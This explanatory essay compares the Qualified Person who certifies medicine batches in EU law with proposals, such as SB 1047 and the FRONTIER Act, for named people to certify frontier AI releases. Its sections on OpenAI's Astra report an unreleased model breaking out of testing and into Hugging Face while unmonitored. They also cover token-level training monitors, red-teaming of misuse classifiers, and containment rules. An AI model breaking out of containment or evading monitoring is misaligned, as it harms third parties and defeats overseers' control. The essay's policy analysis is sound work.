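# Personal liability for certifying frontier AI model releases

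## How medicines and frontier models are released

Personal certification of frontier AI releases is a proposed form of regulation. Before an AI developer releases a new model outside the company, a named individual there (the signer) would sign a statement (the release certificate) and would answer personally for having signed it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Laws often define frontier models by the computing used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

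Personal liability for certifying releases has a working precedent in European medicines law, where a Qualified Person certifies each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. Some AI developers' release procedures also end with approval from an identifiable executive. The procedures leading to the two approvals are very different, although the approvals look alike on paper.

### Certifying a batch of medicine

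A new medicine needs two decisions before it reaches European patients. First, a regulator weighs the evidence on its benefits and risks and, if satisfied, grants a marketing authorisation. The authorisation includes a specification, which is a standard set in advance for testing the product, such as what a tablet must contain and how much of each impurity it may carry. Second, for every batch the factory makes, sometimes over decades, someone must decide whether it is the medicine the regulator approved.

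That second decision belongs to the Qualified Person. Under Article 48 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), every company with a licence to manufacture medicines must have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously at his disposal". Article 49 sets out the training this person needs, and Article 51 sets out their duties. The first is to ensure that the manufacturer has made and checked each batch in compliance with national law and the marketing authorisation. The Qualified Person then "must certify in a register or equivalent document" that "each production batch satisfies the provisions of this Article", and inspectors can ask to see the register for at least five years. The European Parliament (2024) has voted for a new medicines code that would repeal the directive, so the article numbers will change if the code takes effect.

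The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (the rules on how medicine factories operate), sets out what the Qualified Person must do personally and what they can delegate. According to *Finally published*, an industry notice on the text, the Qualified Person must personally see to a short list of responsibilities, but can delegate the work behind a longer list and rely on the manufacturer's quality system for it. NSF International, a consultancy, noted that the revised text also allows someone else to release the batch after certification, under a written procedure or contract, whereas some national regulators had insisted that the Qualified Person do this. The Qualified Person still needs detailed knowledge of the steps that the certificate covers.

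A Qualified Person can veto the sale of a batch, since the manufacturer cannot lawfully sell it without their certificate. The veto is narrow, because a Qualified Person cannot order the company to sell a certified batch and has no say in the regulator's decision to approve the medicine.

Article 51 makes the Qualified Person responsible regardless of their relationship with the manufacturer, which is often their employer. Article 52 leaves enforcement to the member states. They must make sure Qualified Persons perform their duties, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person once disciplinary proceedings begin. National law sets any fines, damages or prison terms, and these differ between countries.

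### From a trained model to a release

The developer of a frontier model does the jobs that the regulator and the factory do for a medicine. It writes a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it then requires, and it judges its own models under that framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But when it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

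Staff use a new model well before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the usual order. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it monitors what the model does and tests its alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

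Capability tests establish what a model could do by itself or in the hands of someone who wanted to cause harm. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, regardless of any plans to release it.

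The capability finding determines how much protection the model needs, and a further round of tests checks whether the protections work. Anthropic's protections include classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, and the company's own testers and paid outsiders try to get past them. OpenAI puts the results of both rounds into written reports. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews them, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Senior management then decides whether to release the model.

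In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitor samples every token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. The designation means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems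 without a person guiding each step. Stronger safeguards then became mandatory.

The same summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A certificate required only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Medicines law can safely place its personal check just before sale, because a batch of tablets waiting in a warehouse for the Qualified Person's decision poses no such danger to the public.

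### Who gives the final approval

Anthropic comes closest to having a signer already. Its policy requires a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to be responsible for carrying the policy out. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records that the post has existed since the first version of the policy in 2023. The post remained after the policy was rewritten in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

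The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, and deciding how to interpret the policy. The main assessment is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of Anthropic's board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

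All of this is approval, and the policy does not mention a signature or personal liability. It also has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The Risk Report is a poor match for a release certificate, because a single report covers all the models that Anthropic has publicly deployed by a certain date. The company publishes a separate risk analysis with a new release only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The two executives are also approving an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections headed "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Threat modeling is sufficient", and no laboratory test could settle these conclusions the way it settles the strength of a tablet.

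The approval can still delay a release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company also limited employees' use of the model and that Amodei left open a further delay in January. No outside body had set the standard the company wants for more capable models, but Amodei wrote that its classifiers against misuse still fell short of it.

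At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects. In the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, that phrase means the chief executive or the chief executive's designee. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). When the company reorganised the committee in 2024, Peters reported for *The Verge* that it would have authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This arrangement may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because the existing text no longer fitted the systems it was building, but in September it was still applying the old thresholds to Astra.

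Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Microsoft's framework of the same month, the executive officers responsible for AI governance received the test results and a recommendation, and they or their delegates made the final decision. Both companies revise these documents, so the details may have changed since.

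### Task, authority and liability

A line such as "the officer approves deployment decisions" does not settle who is responsible, because it does not specify whether the officer does the checking, can block a release, or faces personal consequences if the approval turns out to be wrong. A company can divide these among three people, with one doing the checking, another able to stop a release, and a third facing the penalty.

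A task is assigned work, such as running the biological weapons tests or drafting the risk assessment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the important task of reviewing all the evidence and forming a view on whether the model is safe enough, but management can reject its advice. A company can also withdraw a task at any time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind its catastrophic risk assessments in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A medicines manufacturer is not free to do away with its Qualified Person, because Article 48 obliges it to have one for as long as it holds its licence.

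A person has authority to stop a release if the model stays unreleased when they refuse. They can have this authority without doing any of the testing. The members of OpenAI's board committee run no evaluations, and they learn the results from the managers whose launch they may have to delay. A person can also have this authority without facing a penalty under the framework that grants it, and in all the decisions described above, the framework itself sets no penalty for the individual who approves the release.

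Personal liability means that an individual, as well as or instead of the company, faces a consequence such as a fine, a claim for damages, a ban from the profession or a prosecution. A company cannot create a criminal offence by writing a policy, but it can choose who signs a document that carries legal consequences. If a statute punished whoever signed a false statement that a developer had followed its safety framework, the developer could have its head of compliance sign. That person could be prosecuted even if they had run none of the tests and had no power over the launch date, which the chief executive would still set. Penalties under a contract are milder, but an employee could still lose a bonus or a job over a release that someone else ordered.

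European law prevents most of these arrangements for medicines by requiring that the person who signs the certificate can also block the release and is answerable for it, though others may do much of the checking. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has assigned tasks and a share in the final decision, but the company's policy adds no liability beyond what general law, such as the law on fraud, imposes on anyone. Giving the officer the same role as the signer for medicines would require little change to the company's internal steps, but it would require a statute that bars release without the officer's signature and a definition of what the signature asserts.

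## What the proposals would have a named person sign

Legislators have drafted several proposals that would require a named person to sign a statement about a new frontier AI model. The proposals differ in who signs, when, and what happens to the signer if things go wrong, but most of all in what the signer asserts. An executive might be vouching for a set of test results or promising that the model could never help anyone build a weapon.

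### Four kinds of statement

A statement of fact asserts that the developer ran the reported tests on the model and got the reported results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US federal law passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, requires a similar statement from the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company. They must certify that, as far as they know, each financial report contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Calls for a "Sarbanes-Oxley for AI" start from this precedent. An AI developer's statement would be false if the report gave a lower score on a biological weapons test than the model had achieved, but it would still be true if the developer had chosen a poor test.

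A statement of procedure asserts that the developer followed a set of rules, such as a statute or its own safety framework. Checking it means comparing what the staff did with what the rules required. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law under which large developers would certify that they were complying with their published frameworks, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Such a statement can be true even if the model is dangerous, because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

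In a statement of opinion, the signer asserts that, in their professional judgment, the remaining risk is acceptable. Actuaries sign a similar statement about whether an insurer has set aside enough money for future claims. An honest and competent signer can still be wrong about the model, so a disaster does not by itself show that the signer lied or was careless.

A person who signs a guarantee of safety asserts that the model is safe. The signer's honesty and care don't affect whether that claim is true, and one serious accident is enough to prove it false.

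A single signature can cover several of these, and a document's title is a poor guide to which ones. Asking what evidence would prove the document false is more useful.

### California's Senate Bill 1047

California came close to requiring an executive's signature in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its text, including the signature requirement, changed a good deal between spring and summer.

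The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the bill as it stood on 20 March. That version required a developer to decide, before starting to train a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made any of these harms significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, equally costly conduct by the model itself that would be criminal in a human, and other threats of comparable severity. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider what outside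 experts might get from the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or modifying it in other ways.

A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and send it, with reasons, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The word "reasonably" makes the certification a statement of opinion rather than a guarantee of safety. But the signer had to rule out a dangerous capability, which is harder than judging the remaining risk acceptable, because someone who judges a risk acceptable can admit that the capability exists and point to the safeguards around it. The signer also had to do this before the model existed, when the only evidence was a forecast.

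Signing on these terms was optional under the bill, and it exempted a developer from the bill's main duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the means to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. A medicine manufacturer, by contrast, cannot sell a batch without a certificate.

A developer could also make the determination after training, based on its tests, and certify it up to 30 days after release. A developer that had made an error in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had fixed the problem. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. Supporters and opponents of the bill argued over how much danger of prosecution the word "perjury" created, but the committee's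 analysis shows a more basic gap, since it says that developers must certify but not which person at the developer would sign.

The March text also required a developer without a positive safety determination to certify each year that it was complying with the bill. For this certificate, the text did specify a signer, who had to be the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text that both chambers had passed by 29 August, kept the signature requirement but dropped the positive safety determination and its certificate. Every developer of a covered model would send the state attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by an officer of the same rank.

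Besides asserting compliance, the statement had to assess the harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that following the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed, the tests that supported the statement, and how to contact any outside parties the officer had relied on. This requirement to describe the verification is the most useful in the bill. It would have created a record of what the officer had reviewed, even if that was only a two-page summary, and an investigator could later have compared that record with what the officer should have reviewed.

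The two assessments call for opinions about risk, although the title suggests a statement of procedure. The declaration of compliance also depended on an opinion, because it covered a whole section of the bill, which prohibited releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. To declare compliance truthfully, an officer had to have concluded that no such risk existed.

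The bill set no fine for the officer who signed. It would have let the attorney general sue over violations, and where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The smallest models the bill covered cost just over $100 million in computing, so for them the first fine would have been capped at about $10 million. The bill defined the developer as the person that trains the model, which in practice means the company, and it set separate fines for auditors and for companies that operate large computing clusters. The signing officer would have faced only whatever general law imposes on people who sign false documents.

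From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year, and the lead auditor would have had to sign the report to certify the results. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules could have been fined $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to $10 million for a related series. The bill set no specific penalty for the executive who vouched for the company's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

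### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have only people outside the company sign. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the outside assessors, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

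The bill provides for two sets of outsiders. Every large frontier developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had "substantially complied" with its own safety framework. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, "certifying the results of the audit". This is a statement of procedure, almost the same as the one the auditor would sign under the California bill.

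The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an independent verification organisation, an outside body licensed by the government to assess how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It goes further than an audit because it must judge whether the framework is good enough as well as whether the company follows it. It would report at least every six months, and its "lead assessment partner or equivalent responsible official" would sign each report.

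By signing, the partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organisation was qualified to do the work and had no conflicts of interest, and that it followed the regulations. The report must also assess in detail whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, but the partner certifies only matters of fact and procedure, not that this assessment is right.

The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the report's recommendations. The assessor then has seven days to give its professional opinion on whether that response is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under the bill, what counts as acceptable depends on weighing the model's risks against its benefits. The same partner signs this opinion on the organisation's behalf, and the bill describes it as the organisation's judgment. The developer must then give the government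 the partner's name, business address and telephone number.

Nobody at the developer has to sign anything comparable. Before or at release, the company must publish a report on the model that includes the results of its risk assessments. It must not knowingly make inaccurate statements in that report and could be fined up to $1 million for each violation, with every day counting separately. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer must also register with the government and name its points of contact, but the main contact's job is to receive inquiries.

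#### Immunity for assessors

If a catastrophic risk from a model they had assessed materialises, section 5(q) makes licensed assessors immune from all claims for the resulting loss under federal and state law. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The injured person must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. They also cannot demand documents from the assessor until the assessor has had a chance to get the case dismissed. An assessor that acted consistently with its legal obligations cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

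The exception does not cover property damage. Suppose a model shuts down a port and does $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone. The port's owners could not sue the assessor, even if they could prove that the assessor had deliberately lied about the developer's safeguards. The bill prohibits assessors from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its fines for breaches of the assessment rules apply only to developers.

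It is less clear whether the immunity covers the person who signs. The FRONTIER Act grants it to the organisation and does not mention partners or employees, so on a literal reading the partner who signs has less protection than the firm. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, but omits that law's express protection for employees. A court might well decide that Congress meant to protect the signer too, since the immunity would achieve little if claimants could sue the partner instead.

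Only licensed assessors have immunity. A yearly auditor who certifies that a company followed its own rules would face ordinary liability, while an assessor that gives an opinion on catastrophic risk would face almost none. This difference may be deliberate, since the assessor's question is harder, the potential damages are larger, and firms might refuse the work without protection.

An assessor's main risk under the bill would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the assessor verified turn out to have lacked acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The assessor can keep it by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. There is no exception for a careful assessor that missed a problem nobody could have foreseen. The partner signs an opinion, but the licence rule holds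 the firm to something close to a guarantee. Revocation would end the firm's business, but the bill would not penalise the partner personally.

#### Prison for defying an order

The bill does allow imprisonment in one case. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or wilfully directed someone else to break it, could be imprisoned for up to ten years and fined up to $1 million per violation. This would clearly cover a chief executive who released a model in defiance of an order. An individual could therefore be held liable for a release without having signed a certificate. The court would also mostly avoid having to judge the risk after the event, because it would only have to decide whether the defendant knowingly disobeyed.

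#### The bill's prospects

The House referred H.R. 9925 to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said the bill would not advance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline that keeps outside evaluation for developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue and adds corrective orders for serious risks that a developer has not addressed. No frontier AI bill had reached a vote of the full House or Senate by late November, but the Democrats take control of both chambers in January and the committee will have a new chair.

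Two newer bills compete with it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require government approval before each release. A release certificate would fit easily into such a licensing system, since a named executive could sign the application, but its purpose would change. Once an official has to approve the model, the executive's most important job is to make sure that the official has accurate information, and a statement of fact may be enough for that.

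### Laws already in force

Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of these laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, a description that does not include personal certification.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require the officer's signature that SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also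 penalizes the developer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more reasoning from the companies that choose to sign it. By the time a company puts one of the most capable models on the market, it must send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is a statement of the company's opinion. The code also tells companies to allocate responsibility for these risks among their managers and staff, but the allocation is an internal matter. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine the model's provider but has no equivalent fine for the manager in charge.

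China comes closer to requiring a personal signature. Under rules in force since 2022, providers of online services that can shape public opinion must file details of their algorithms within ten working days of starting the service. The filing names a person responsible for the algorithm's security. Generative AI services also need a security assessment before they open to the public. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document under which a company that carried out this assessment itself had to have at least three people sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person in charge of the part on legality. China's Cybersecurity Law separately allows fines on managers who are directly responsible for a company's violations.

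The 2024 Chinese document had companies assess their service against a list of requirements, many of them about training data and forbidden content, and record a result for each one. The three signers were attesting to that procedure, not certifying that a frontier model's risk was acceptable. The fines on managers depend on a breach of the law, not on the signature.

As described, none of these laws penalises a named individual for wrongly certifying that a frontier model was safe enough to release. An executive who lied to investors or regulators about a model could still be prosecuted for fraud or a similar offence, as in any other industry.

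### When each signature falls due

A Qualified Person signs for every batch before it goes on sale. The two American bills follow different timetables, and neither requires a signature before release.

| Signature | New model | Update to a released model | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 in March 2024: developer's certificate | Before training, or up to 30 days after release if the developer makes the determination later | The original certificate must already allow for later modifications | Before training, if the developer can make the determination then |
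| SB 1047 as passed: officer's statement | Within 30 days after first release, then yearly | For most updates, nothing until the next yearly statement | Within 30 days after first use for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance |
| FRONTIER Act: lead auditor's signature | Yearly, regardless of releases | Yearly | Yearly, as part of auditing the framework |
| FRONTIER Act: lead assessment partner's signature | At least every six months, regardless of releases | Same cycle, plus an extra opinion if a change overturns an earlier finding | Same cycle, since the assessment covers internal use |

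The California bill would have given the officer 30 days after a model's release to sign, which would have weakened the officer's position. The deadline would have given them a reason to check the model before release, but by the time they refused to sign, customers might have been using it for weeks. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could not have got them back.

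Developers often change a model after its release, and a certificate for every small change would soon become a formality. The California bill therefore used a threshold based on computing power. Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new model that needed its own statement. Anything smaller would not, provided that the developer had already submitted a statement for the original. This threshold is easy to apply but poorly suited to safety, because removing a model's safeguards or connecting it to powerful new tools takes very little computing. Under the bill, neither change would have required a new signature before the next yearly one.

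In the FRONTIER Act, the term "substantial modification" covers a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition describes the dangerous cases better, but someone still has to decide when a new assessment is necessary. By itself, a substantial modification requires only an unsigned public report from the developer. A signed opinion would follow only if the assessor concluded that the change had undermined its earlier findings, and the bill's deadlines allow up to three weeks between that conclusion and the signature.

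The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case for all of these timetables because it happened during an internal evaluation. The California bill as passed would not have required the officer's statement, because it exempted use of a model for "reasonable evaluation". A prosecutor might have argued that an evaluation without the company's usual monitoring was not reasonable. Even if that argument had succeeded, the officer would have had 30 days after the use began to file the statement.

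The signature in the March version came earliest, before training, but it would not have helped much either. A company that underestimated its model, as OpenAI did, might have signed in good faith and been wrong. If it had been more cautious and declined to sign, the bill would have required safeguards, and any benefit would have come from them rather than from a signature.

The FRONTIER Act does better because its assessors must examine internal use as well as releases. An assessor reviewing OpenAI's risk monitoring in the spring might have noticed that the company did not apply it to every model under test, depending on the timing of the six-monthly report and how closely the assessor looked at test environments. Most of the bill's other tools apply after an incident. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, and the government could then order a special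 assessment or suspend the model's use.

In the announcement of the bill from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that by late August another cosponsor, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models during testing.

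Such a containment rule could include a signature, but it would need to come earlier than a release certificate and assert much less. Before a powerful new model first runs with access to tools, a named person could sign a statement that the sandbox has no open route to the internet, that the monitoring is on, and that someone is on call to respond to an alarm. An engineer can check each of these facts the same day. Nobody would have to judge whether the model was safe, which the company would still be testing.

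## Checking conformity and judging open-ended risk

The main objection to personal certification of frontier models is that a Qualified Person signs a claim they can check, whereas an AI executive would sign one they can't. A Qualified Person signs a conformity certificate, which states that a product meets a specification. The signer of a release certificate would often be making a risk judgment, a conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable when no specification settles the answer. In steps, the objection runs:

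1. Personal certification is fair and useful only if the signer can find out whether the certificate is true.
2. A Qualified Person can find out, because someone else fixed a testable specification beforehand.
3. No such specification exists for a frontier model.
4. So the practice does not carry over from medicines to frontier models.

The argument also assumes that a signer without a specification has no other way of finding out.

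### What a signer has to be able to know

The objection holds for guarantees of safety. Nobody can know that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, so a person who signed such a guarantee would risk liability for events they could not foresee or control.

But many professionals, including the actuaries who approve insurers' reserves, sign statements that only later events can prove right or wrong. A doctor who certifies that a patient is fit to drive doesn't know whether the patient will have a seizure next month. Most people accept these arrangements as fair because the signer can still know whether they examined the evidence a competent colleague would have examined and honestly reached the conclusion they signed.

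Fairness therefore requires less than the objection implies, but it is harder to show that certification is useful. A signed opinion about a frontier model is useful to the public only if the informed people who sign such opinions tend to be right. Actuaries find out within some years whether their reserves were adequate, but someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from a model at one in 10,000 would need thousands of comparable releases to learn whether that figure was accurate.

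### How much a Qualified Person can check

A specification gives the Qualified Person less certainty than the objection implies. Many laboratory tests destroy the product, so the manufacturer tests only a sample. For a large batch of an injectable medicine, the standard European sterility test uses 20 containers. If 1% of the containers in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated, a random sample of 20 will include none of them about 82% of the time.

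The Qualified Person can still certify the batch with confidence, because most of the assurance comes from the manufacturing process. The manufacturer has shown that heating sealed vials to a set temperature for a set time kills microbes, and the records show that the equipment heated this batch to that temperature for that time. Under the European Commission's Annex 16, Qualified Persons should have continuing assurance that they are right to rely on the manufacturer's quality system.

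AI developers have no equivalent of the heating cycle. They keep detailed records of how they trained a model, but they cannot work out from those records what it will do. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Even a perfect specification would therefore not be enough, because a signer would still lack the understanding of the process needed to judge a whole batch from a small sample.

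Defenders of personal certification can fairly point out that Qualified Persons also have to exercise judgment. Suppose a mixer runs for 40 minutes instead of the authorised 30, and the finished tablets pass every test. Section 3 of Annex 16 lets the Qualified Person consider certifying the batch. The company must first investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause, and a risk assessment must conclude that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. For biological medicines, such as vaccines, the assessment must allow for unexpected effects from any departure from the approved process.

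*Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016), a post by the MHRA Inspectorate, Britain's medicines inspectors, shows that the Qualified Person takes responsibility for a batch even when no specification covers whether a deviation, such as ten extra minutes of mixing, matters. Personal responsibility and professional judgment can therefore go together, which defeats any version of the objection that treats certification as only checking against a specification.

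The deviation rule is too narrow to cover frontier models, however. The Qualified Person may use this judgment only if the medicine, its ingredients and its packaging still meet their registered specifications. The deviation must also be unexpected, so a company cannot plan a change and then ask the Qualified Person to excuse it. Within those limits, the Qualified Person judges one departure from a process that has already produced many good batches. The signer for a new frontier model would have no approved version to compare it with.

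### A standard the developer can rewrite

A medicine manufacturer cannot change its product's specification by itself. To keep using an altered process, it may need the regulator to approve a variation, a formal change to the marketing authorisation.

A frontier developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, if a model passed a given capability level, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. GovAI notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

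Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets.

Anthropic's reasons are relevant to the objection. It had found capability levels set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and testing methods could not establish whether a model had reached one. Anthropic gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. It could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish. In doubtful cases, the company applied the stricter safeguards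 as a precaution.

Anthropic also said that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements and that governments had been slow to act. Competition was also a factor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Suppose Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had been required to certify that the company was complying with its framework. A certificate signed on 23 February would have covered the commitment to pause, but an identically worded one signed two days later would not, and both could have been true. Anthropic's changelog lists four more versions by 8 July. Some revisions may have been minor, but a reader would still need to know which version the certificate referred to.

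Anthropic made the February change openly and explained it at length. It acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to comply with, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Personal liability would make that option more tempting, because an executive who could be prosecuted over a false certificate of compliance would have good reason to want a framework that is easy to meet. Senior executives usually have a say in its contents.

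Legislation could reduce this problem by fixing which version of a framework applies before testing starts and requiring outside approval for any later weakening. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would do this only in part. It would have the Under Secretary for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Above that minimum, a large developer could change its framework and publish its justification up to 30 days later. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the following week and explain the change after customers had started using the model.

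### A safety framework as the specification

Another reply to the objection is that a specification doesn't have to come from a regulator. If a developer's own framework is precise enough, the signer can check the model against it. California's SB 1047 took this approach. The bill would have required each developer's safety protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed them. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

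This would have given a signer concrete requirements to check. A protocol might require the developer to run named tests on the final version of the model, give outside testers 200 hours with it and keep a certain classifier on for all customers. An officer could find out within a few days whether the developer had met each requirement, and an investigator could later check whether the officer had been right.

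But an objective requirement can still be the wrong one. Anthropic's experience with biology shows why it is hard to write a requirement that is both precise and relevant. "The model scores below 40% on this test" is easy to check, but may reveal little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. "The model gives no significant help to a person with basic training" addresses that risk directly, but two competent experts could disagree about whether the same results meet it. A law that rewards requirements that are easy to check will tend to produce more of the first kind.

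SB 1047 also required the officer to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. A Qualified Person has no comparable duty to assess whether the marketing authorisation is good enough. Annex 16 assigns ultimate responsibility for a medicine's safety and efficacy to the company that holds the authorisation.
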